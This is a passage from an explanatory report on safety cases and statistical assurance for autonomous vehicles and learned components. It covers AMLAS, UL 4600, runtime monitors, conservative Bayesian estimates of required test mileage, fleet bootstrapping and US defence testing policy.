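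Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example's pictures come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that do not appear on British roads. They also have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Completeness is hard to achieve because it requires samples of every viable combination of conditions, and the six listed features have up to 1,728 combinations.

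In stage 4, developers train the model and record the reasons for each important decision, such as starting from a network built for an autonomous truck. If several versions meet the requirements, they choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

Stage 5 is independent verification. Testers use data that the developers have not seen, chosen to include difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can also measure how thick the fog can get before the detector fails its requirement.

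Stage 6 covers deployment. Engineers rerun the tests on the car's own computer, record their assumptions about its hardware and surroundings, and plan how to monitor those assumptions in service. They repeat this stage for every update.

Teams have applied AMLAS to the SMIRK braking system, a satellite wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but they don't establish how to choose precise safety metrics, and the method's developers are still evaluating how well it works. In another medical project, deploying an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the design analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

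### UL 4600 and the whole vehicle

AMLAS covers one component, while UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case that developers begin during design and maintain throughout the vehicle's life.

The standard lists many topics to consider, graded from mandatory to recommended, along with common pitfalls. For example, a developer who claims that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often it misses objects and how often it detects nonexistent ones, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard. These lists could help a team notice a missing claim before building anything.

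UL 4600 does not set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* makes clear. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the people who create the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. The standard requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can be an employee of the developer, and the developer does not have to publish the case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, says the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable. Conformity is therefore better evidence of a thorough argument than of a low accident rate.

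A bill in the US Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require makers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Keeping the argument current

A safety case can become wrong when the system or its surroundings change. The US defence research agency DARPA created its Assured Autonomy programme to address this problem. Its goal, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, is for engineers to provide assurance "provisionally at design time" and then monitor, update and evaluate it in operation. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains that developers first supply conditional evidence and later replace it with measured values. For example, a case might initially rely on an estimate that a robot's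 detector misses 2 per cent of people in rain. If the detector turned out to miss 5 per cent, engineers would have to check whether the rest of the argument still held.

With DARPA funding, a team led from Vanderbilt University built a set of tools for developing a safety argument alongside the design. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan et al., 2019) describes how the tools link a claim to the part of the system it concerns and to the test results or proofs that support it. The tools also store the training data and trained networks, so engineers can trace and reproduce the evidence.

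Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how a vehicle can check one of the argument's assumptions while it runs. They trained a simulated car's camera network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20, on a scale that goes up to 100. Tests in those conditions say little about heavier rain. The team therefore trained a second network to compress each image and redraw it. This network redraws familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each new image, the monitor calculates

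*p* = the fraction of stored reference images with a redrawing error at least as large

The monitor raises an alarm after a run of small values. In simulation, it reacted quickly and gave few false alarms. An alarm means the scene is unlike the training data. This is a reason to doubt the camera network's output, but the output may still be correct.

Other researchers have automated part of the safety argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The team modelled this design with two tools. RoboChart checks the logic, for example that the controller can never get stuck, and PRISM calculates probabilities, such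 as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area.

Whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties that PRISM checks, a plugin runs PRISM again and rebuilds the matching part of the safety case. It creates a main claim that the robot model satisfies all the properties, a smaller claim for each property, and a link from each claim to its result. Engineers still have to add the RoboChart results by hand, and markers for evidence that can't be collected until the robot is operating. The team demonstrated only the design phase, on a model of a robot with no learned components, and left the operating and update phases for future work.

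This automation prevents copying errors, but it does not check whether a property expresses what the engineers meant. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Their formula requires only that radiation be at warning level at some point while the robot is in that mode. A robot could satisfy it by responding to one warning and ignoring the next. The team's separate logic check does require the right speed after every reading, so the design may well be sound. But a reader who saw only the generated claim could believe PRISM had proved more than it had.

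### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining a network leaves some of the evidence in a safety case valid. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Engineers would follow the links from the changed part to every claim that depends on it, then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and its importance for safety.

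If the city retrained the delivery robot's detector with more pictures of umbrellas and changed nothing else, the analysis could look like this:

| Existing evidence | Status after retraining | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Valid if the robot's task and operating domain are unchanged | Keep it |
| Brake tests | Valid | Keep them |
| Checks of the old image labels | Valid | Check the new labels only |
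| Detector's test scores | Invalid | Repeat the tests, with new images if the old errors guided the retraining |
| Proofs about the detector | Invalid | Run them again |
| Share of the detector's misses that the scanner catches | Uncertain | Test the scanner on the new detector's misses |

The last row is easy to overlook because the scanner itself hasn't changed. Suppose the old detector mostly missed people with umbrellas, whom the scanner detects well. If the new detector mostly misses people in black clothing, which reflects less laser light, the scanner may catch a smaller share of the people the detector misses. Test trips with the old version are also difficult to classify, because their value depends on how similarly the two versions behave.

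Analyzing how a change affects the safety argument requires accurate links between claims and evidence. If a link is missing, engineers may keep evidence that no longer applies. Too many links cause needless work, and Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found current change analyses overly pessimistic. UL 4600 requires developers to address the risks of software updates, which gives them a reason to record these links during design, when they still remember why each test was necessary.

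### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that agrees with them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, as the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. A 2014 post in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, apparently by Leveson, adds that reviewers have the same bias as authors and argues that detailed rules based on past experience would work better. Such rules are reasonable for brakes, but regulators have much less experience with learned components on which to base them.

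Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

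MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the Nimrod inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* make a narrower claim, that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

Work on the Nimrod safety case also began late. It started in 2001, but the design flaws that contributed to the fire dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Developers who start a safety case at the concept stage have no 30-year record to make them complacent, but they may still be biased because they want their project to succeed.

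Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Two of them helped develop AMLAS, so this concession comes from supporters of safety cases.

### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

In Assurance 2.0, the method behind Bloomfield and colleagues' templates, building a safety case includes searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false.

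The delivery robot's case has at least one of each. If engineers ran the brake tests with new tyres, the results might not apply to worn ones. This undercuts the third claim, although the robot might still stop in time. The assumption that people stand still leads to a rebutting defeater. The robot takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. The scanner would have to detect them about 4.3 metres away, so a range of 2 metres is not enough. Even if all three smaller claims are true, the robot could still be moving when it touches someone. The engineers can now specify a longer range or a lower speed.

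The authors record each defeater in the case and answer it with new evidence, a changed claim or a changed design. They can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's templates. Bringing in outsiders is sensible because authors may raise only the objections they already know how to answer. Even so, this search is unlikely to remove confirmation bias completely. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case without it.

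Measurements in service can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and exceeding the limit means the claim is false. For the delivery robot, one indicator could be how often the scanner stops it for a person the camera has missed. Engineers could then notice a problem with the detector before anyone is hurt.

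Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, suggest a further check on the indicators. If an accident happens while every indicator for the lower-level claims is within its limit, those indicators failed to give a warning. For example, if the robot hit a person while its detection, reaction and braking figures all looked normal, the engineers would know that something was missing from their measurements or their argument. This check does not require anyone to suspect a mistake beforehand, but it works only after an accident, so engineers still need to look for defeaters during design.

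## How early evidence changes confidence in performance

A safety case gives reasons to believe that a system is safe but does not quantify how much testing those reasons can replace. Bayesian statistics offers a way to calculate this. An assessor first uses what is known before the test to state how probable each failure rate is, then revises those probabilities using the test results.

Suppose the delivery robot may fail on at most one trip in 1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the robot is either good, failing once in 10,000 trips, or bad, failing once in 500. It completes 1,000 trips without a failure. A good robot would do this about 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one about 14 per cent. An assessor who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 87 per cent confident that the robot is good. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident, perhaps because of proofs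 and brake tests, should now be 98 per cent confident.

In reality the failure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, so the assessor needs a prior distribution, which spreads probability over all these rates. After *k* failures in *n* trips, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate *x* by

*x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

which measures how well that rate explains the result. The confidence that the true rate is at most *p* is the total for all rates up to *p*, divided by the total for all rates.

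Here, 95 per cent confidence means a 95 per cent probability that the car meets the limit, given the prior and the results. In RAND's calculation of 275 million miles, "confidence" instead described how rarely an unsafe car would pass the test.

### Why a complete prior is hard to justify

An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000" by pointing to similar projects. Hardly anyone could defend a curve that gives a probability for every range of rates, so assessors often choose one because it is mathematically convenient.

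A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For deaths per mile, this implies a 50 per cent chance that the car kills someone at least once every two miles. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Both are supposed to be roughly neutral, but the choice between them affects how many miles a car must drive without a death to give 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The uniform prior requires about 275 million miles and the Jeffreys prior about 176 million.

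Zhao and colleagues warn that when the car has had few or no failures, the result is very sensitive to assumptions the assessor never meant to make. If the car had failed many times, the data would outweigh the prior, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

### The least favourable prior

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor gives the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real vehicle, since a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

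For a test without failures, this prior is easy to find. A car with failure rate *x* passes with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which falls as *x* rises. Confidence will be lowest if good cars are as unlikely as possible to pass and bad cars as likely as possible. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of θ at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, the best rate that still violates the claim. It puts nothing between ε and *p*, because rates there would support the claim. The confidence *c* after the test is then

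*c* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Dividing the probability that the claim is true by the probability that it is false gives

*c* / (1 − *c*) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ

When both rates are small, the last factor is almost exactly e raised to the power *n*(*p* − ε). Taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company that aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The company wants 95 per cent confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If θ is 0.9, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2.11 and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by *p* − ε gives 69 million miles. Other values of θ give very different answers:

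| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 30 per cent | 351 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 70 per cent | 194 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent or more | None |

The method requires fewer miles than RAND's 275 million only if θ is above about 0.49. In the last row, the assessor is already 95 per cent confident, so no test is needed to reach that level. An unjustified θ could therefore remove the road test altogether.

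The length of the test depends much less on the goal than on the company's confidence in it, θ. If the company aimed for a car only ten times safer than human drivers and kept θ at 0.9, the test would grow from 69 to 76 million miles. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 shortens the test by 125 million miles. For this claim, strong evidence for a modest goal would therefore help a developer more than weak evidence for an ambitious one.

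No number of miles can support a bound tighter than the goal, ε, because the assessor's statement is consistent with a car whose rate is exactly ε. Bounds only slightly looser than ε are possible but take many miles. With θ at 0.9, the method needs more miles than the classical test for any bound below about 1.3 times ε.

When the reliability target is less demanding, an ordinary test programme can achieve these reductions in testing. If the city were 90 per cent confident that its delivery robot fails on at most one trip in 10,000, it would need about 830 trips without a failure to support the limit of one failure in 1,000 trips, compared with 3,000 under the classical formula.

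### What one death does to the calculation

Suppose one person dies during the 69 million miles. A single death fits best with a rate of one per 69 million miles, or 1.44 × 10⁻⁸, which is slightly worse than the human rate. The least favourable prior now puts 1 − θ there. It also moves θ from ε down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because an almost perfect car would be very unlikely to kill anyone. The two possibilities then have these weights:

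- **The car meets the goal:** 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁶
- **The car violates the claim:** 0.1 × 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.37 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

The factor 0.37 is the chance of no death in the remaining miles. The first weight is about 0.0002 per cent of the total, so the guaranteed confidence falls from 95 per cent to almost nothing. To restore 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to reach a total of about 1.56 billion miles without another death.

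The figure of 0.0002 per cent is the lowest probability that the car is safe that the assessor's two statements allow, not the best estimate. It depends heavily on the floor, and a floor of 10⁻¹² would give about 0.2 per cent. The floor had no effect on the failure-free calculation, so an assessor might have chosen it with little thought.

An assessor who kept the old prior, with θ at ε, would calculate about 16 per cent. This is far too optimistic as a worst case, because the old prior was the most pessimistic one only for a test without deaths. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most pessimistic prior depends on the results, the assessor's beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

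### Records that leave out the type of failure

The model also matters when records are incomplete. An emergency monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and a log may record only that it failed. In August 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* showed that ignoring the type of failure can make an assessor's answer much too optimistic, rather than more cautious as one might expect.

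Leaving the failure type out of the log makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter greatly after one. Suppose the assessor has evidence only that the monitor's total failure rate cannot be below some tiny floor. A good monitor might then almost never miss a danger, with nearly all of its rare failures being false alarms. If the log records a missed danger, a good monitor is very unlikely to have produced it, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "failure", the event could have been a false alarm, and the calculation wrongly suggests that confidence can recover.

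Evidence that neither type of failure can be rarer than some minimum makes it possible for confidence to recover, but this may take far longer than one would estimate from a record that doesn't separate the two types. In one case in the paper, the monitor needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as when failure types were ignored.

An assessor who has only coarse records can calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest. Recording the failure type is better, which is another reason to plan the vehicle's recorder during design.

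All these calculations also assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others, but outcomes may be correlated when miles share the same weather or road. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, a long run without failures at first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it, since the run may have been long because conditions stayed easy. The 2026 paper found the same pattern for its monitor, although the two models' results agreed for longer when the assessor had less doubt about independence.

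### What could justify prior confidence

The formula gives the number of miles a given θ can replace, but the assessor still has to justify θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding the fraction that turned out to be as safe as claimed after long use. The assessor would lower this fraction to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it if the new system performed well in simulation.

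In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose two ways to get such a figure for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of error those objectives address. They could also count how many such systems have been used without ever failing in that way. Rushby and colleagues accept that both approaches have weaknesses.

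A track record strong enough for the car example would be very hard to assemble. By the formula for a test without failures, a developer would need 29 comparable past projects, all successful, to have 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such projects succeed. Confirming by driving alone that even one of those projects had produced cars 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death. *Conservative claims for probability of perfection* applies similarly pessimistic reasoning to earlier systems that have run without failure, which lets an assessor give some credit to an incomplete record, but no such method can replace the evidence from miles that haven't been driven.

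Early evidence about the system itself can help, but a proof or simulation cannot justify more confidence than we have in its model of the world.

A verified fallback is probably the best basis for a high θ. Zhao and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when a simple safety system with no learned parts can prevent accidents by itself and engineers can verify it thoroughly. These conditions may be realistic in a factory or a mine, but hardly in ordinary traffic. The safety system's success rate also depends on the situations the main controller gets into, so nobody can estimate its effectiveness separately from the vehicle, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

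They also give two examples of systems that were expensive to develop and verify but still began service with serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Counting the same assumption twice

Developers usually have several kinds of early evidence. Combining them as if their errors were independent can make θ, the confidence that the system meets its goal, too high. Suppose a proof and a simulation study would each show that a car meets its goal if sound, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. If their errors were independent, both would be unsound only 4 per cent of the time, and θ would be 96 per cent.

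Now suppose that both use the same camera model, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, both fail together. Each must then have about an 11 per cent chance of failing for some other reason, to make up its total of 20 per cent. The chance that both are unsound is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

so θ is only 89 per cent. In the car example, the company would need about 80 million miles without a death, but by counting the camera model twice it would conclude that it needed none.

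*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) addresses this problem by calculating confidence in a claim differently depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are. Engineers still have to notice the shared camera model, which is easier if the safety case records the assumptions behind each piece of evidence.

Some researchers doubt that confidence figures can be taken at face value. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of advanced AI models for cyberattacks, suggests that such figures could help decision makers compare options even if they fail as absolute probabilities. This is reasonable for choosing between two designs, but the mileage formula still needs an absolute value of θ. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described supporting strong enough prior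 beliefs for cars as an unsolved problem, and nothing published since appears to have solved it.

### Starting with a small fleet

Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a circular problem for developers in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Only large-scale use can establish how safe a self-driving car is, but until then its safety is too uncertain to justify large-scale use. One way to avoid this problem is to limit the safety claim to the next few months instead of the car's whole life.

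Rushby and colleagues base such a claim on the probability π that a system contains no dangerous faults. If it does contain some, let *q* be its chance of failing on each trip. The chance of completing *n* trips without a failure is

π + (1 − π)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. A system with a 90 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing dangerously, however long people use it.

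Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation can certify software without impossible amounts of testing. Flight tests may provide about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of a successful airliner type may make 100 million to a billion. The tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but with enough prior confidence they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those six months of flights then support a prediction for the next six months, with a larger fleet.

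Bishop and colleagues call this way of growing a fleet confidence bootstrapping, and they calculated how fast the fleet can grow. Their confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that a given amount of past safe operation supports, assuming the least favourable value of *q*. If the prior confidence is 92 per cent and the operator wants a 95 per cent chance of no accident, the horizon is five times the past operation, so two months of safe operation with a fixed fleet support another ten months.

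The prior confidence required rises with the length of the horizon:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95 per cent chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 82 per cent |
| 2 | 88 per cent |
| 5 | 92 per cent |
| 10 | 93 per cent |
| 100 | 95 per cent |

Operating experience provides much of the confidence in performance over a short future period, but when that period is 100 times longer than the past operation, nearly all the confidence must exist before operation begins.

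A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate safely for 24 months, and these 120 vehicle-months support another 600. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600 vehicle-months, but if the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses them up in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate from the start, and past operation supports *k* times as much future operation, the horizon is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the calendar time so far. When *k* is five, this multiple is 1.45, so one safe year supports about 17 more months.

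A factory crane with a simple, well-verified monitor can plausibly be claimed to be free of dangerous faults, but a car with learned parts in city traffic cannot. For the car, Bishop and colleagues use the method only as an approximation during early tests. In their example, the developer is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident. The developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months would justify another 39 vehicle-months, or just over four months for the nine cars.

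The method no longer works after a single accident. It also requires the vehicle and its operating conditions to stay the same, so it suits a mine lorry better than a car whose developer keeps changing the software.

Small fleets are also sensible because the risk in early use depends mainly on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion per use. The assessor is 99 per cent confident in the claim and believes that, if it is wrong, the probability is at most one in 1,000. The upper limit on the risk of the next use is then

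0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This limit is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Improving the claim to one in 10 billion would barely change the limit, but halving the doubt would halve it. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which a thorough assessment proved badly wrong.

### Moving evidence to a new version or place

If a developer changes the vehicle or takes it to a new city, old miles may still count for something. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for one more number, the confidence φ that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death in city A, where θ is 0.9, the additional miles needed in city B for the same claim are:

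| Confidence that city B is no worse | Miles without a death in city B |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The figure in the last row exceeds the 69 million miles needed in city A, even though the car started there with no road testing. This is because the assessor had strong prior confidence about city A itself, but for city B has only a comparison with city A. If the proofs and the fallback apply equally in city B, the assessor should say so and use that evidence directly.

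More miles in city A can even make the result worse. If φ is 0.8 and the car has an extremely long record in city A, the least favourable explanation is that the car is almost perfect there and inadequate in city B. As the record gets longer, this explanation becomes more probable, and the amount of testing required in city B starts to increase.

Another paper from August 2026, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, applies the method to a change in operating domain. The car and the city stay the same, but the season changes from winter to summer, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car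 fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones, so old evidence was worth about an eighth as much as new evidence. Its value also levels off, because no amount of winter driving can remove the 10 per cent doubt about summer. The ratio is only an illustration, because the paper is short, omits the proof of its main theorem and uses a single set of assumptions. The example also moves from harder to easier conditions, and a developer that tested in summer and wanted to operate in winter would have little basis for a high φ.

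### Better performance and better grounds for confidence

Early work can make a system perform better or give people better grounds for confidence in it, and either can happen without the other. For example, retraining the delivery robot's detector with umbrella pictures may well make the robot safer, but until someone tests the new version, the city may have less reason to trust it than it had to trust the old one.

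An independent inspection that finds no faults doesn't make a robot any safer, but it gives people a better reason to believe that the robot is safe. According to Rushby and colleagues, much of the assurance of critical aircraft software works like this. The DO-178C guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for less critical software (level D). By the time assessors check these objectives, they expect to find no faults, and finding some would cast serious doubt on how the developer had worked. In their theory, the additional objectives mainly increase confidence that the software has no dangerous faults.

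Finding a fault can improve a system and reduce confidence in it at the same time. Correcting ten errors in a robot's braking software probably makes the robot safer, but an assessor who had expected none now has reason to suspect that more remain.

Improving performance can also be poor evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues studied 528 occasions over 51 months when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's test cars. Takeovers became less frequent, and by the end, their models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but reject them as a basis for safety decisions. Drivers may take over less often because they trust the car more or have stopped paying close attention. A trend across past versions also cannot show whether the latest update has made the car worse.

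The opposite error is to raise confidence without good grounds. If an assessor raised θ from 70 to 90 per cent because of results from a simulator with unrealistically clean lidar data, the required road test would shrink by 125 million miles, even though the car would be no safer.

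## How programmes have organised early assurance, and with what results

People who test a design early need access to the developer's plans, data and unfinished software, and enough independence from the developer to report that the design is failing. The US Department of Defense has been trying to give its testers more access, but in 2025 it cut the office that independently judges weapons.

### Who tests a weapon, and when

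A contractor tests its own product first, then government developmental testers do, and then the military services' operational testers. In the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. The Director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, which created the Director's office in 1983.

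When these groups tested one after another, their results mainly informed a few formal decisions, such as whether to begin full production. In its 2025 guidebooks, the Department of Defense calls for continuous testing to inform decisions throughout development and after a system enters service.

A year earlier, a committee of outside advisers had recommended a similar change in the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). The board argued that the right way to test a learned component depends on how quickly its developers must update it, and gave three examples:

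| System | How quickly it must change | What human testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of large military targets | Infrequently | Test each version independently |
| Countermeasures against improvised bombs | Within days or hours | Review the overall results of automated tests |
| Electronic warfare that adapts to an enemy's signals | Faster than people can react | Test limits on its inputs and outputs before deployment |

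Nobody can test each new behaviour of the electronic warfare system before the system uses it. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from early work on the limits, as it does for a runtime monitor.

The board also found that formal reviews were delaying software. The developers of a system for air operations centres were testing as they went and could have delivered new features much faster than the review process allowed.

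However, the Department of Defense acknowledges that giving developers results quickly conflicts with keeping those results credible, and that the conflict gets worse when updates arrive weekly or daily. If the delivery robot received new software every week, the 3,000 failure-free trips would have to fit into that week, so ten robots would each have to make about 43 trips a day. Continuous testing can find faults at that pace, but it cannot support a strict claim about each version without a large fleet or an argument that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

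### Advice without binding rules

The guidebooks are advisory, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the department's binding policies instead. It looked for four practices it had observed at leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as the design develops, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting users' opinions throughout.

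GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that these practices were largely missing from the policies for the two types of programme that account for most weapons spending. A programme manager could therefore follow the policies and still bring in testers late. The practices were also missing from key documents of the eight programmes that GAO reviewed.

GAO also thinks the underlying cause of delays is usually an optimistic plan that testing exposes, although programme managers often blame the problems that testers discover. In June 2025, 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first version, compared with an average of ten years in a 2019 review.

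GAO made 13 recommendations. The department and the military services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to agree on a process for continuing feedback from users. GAO listed all 13 as open in March 2026. The department planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy planned to revise theirs by the end of 2027. The policies for buying weapons were due to be revised by January 2028.

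In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons faster. His January 2026 Department of War memorandum, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, also endorses "continuous test and evaluation" as part of the department's AI strategy.

### Who may see which data

For operational testing of learned components, the department does have a binding document. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, distinguishes four sets of data:

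| Dataset | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Compare versions and tune settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Shared by developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judge performance in realistic operations | Testers only |

The shared test set lets both sides check that they measure performance in the same way. The independent set prevents developers from tuning the model to the final test. The independent set must include unfamiliar situations as well as ones that resemble the training data. For the delivery robot, testers might include scenes with people holding umbrellas, but also scenes with wheelchair users and people carrying large boxes.

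The independent test set must share no examples with the developer's data. Testers can check this directly only if they can see that data, but the developer must not see the test set.

The independent set becomes less secret with use, because the developer learns something about it from each fault that testers report. The manual suggests that testers may enlarge the set over time, which should help if they keep adding new kinds of situation.

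None of this is possible if the contract keeps the developer's data private. The manual therefore tells operational testers to help draft contracts that provide access to the datasets and to the model's structure, weights and training method. Programme managers must make sure that testers receive the data.

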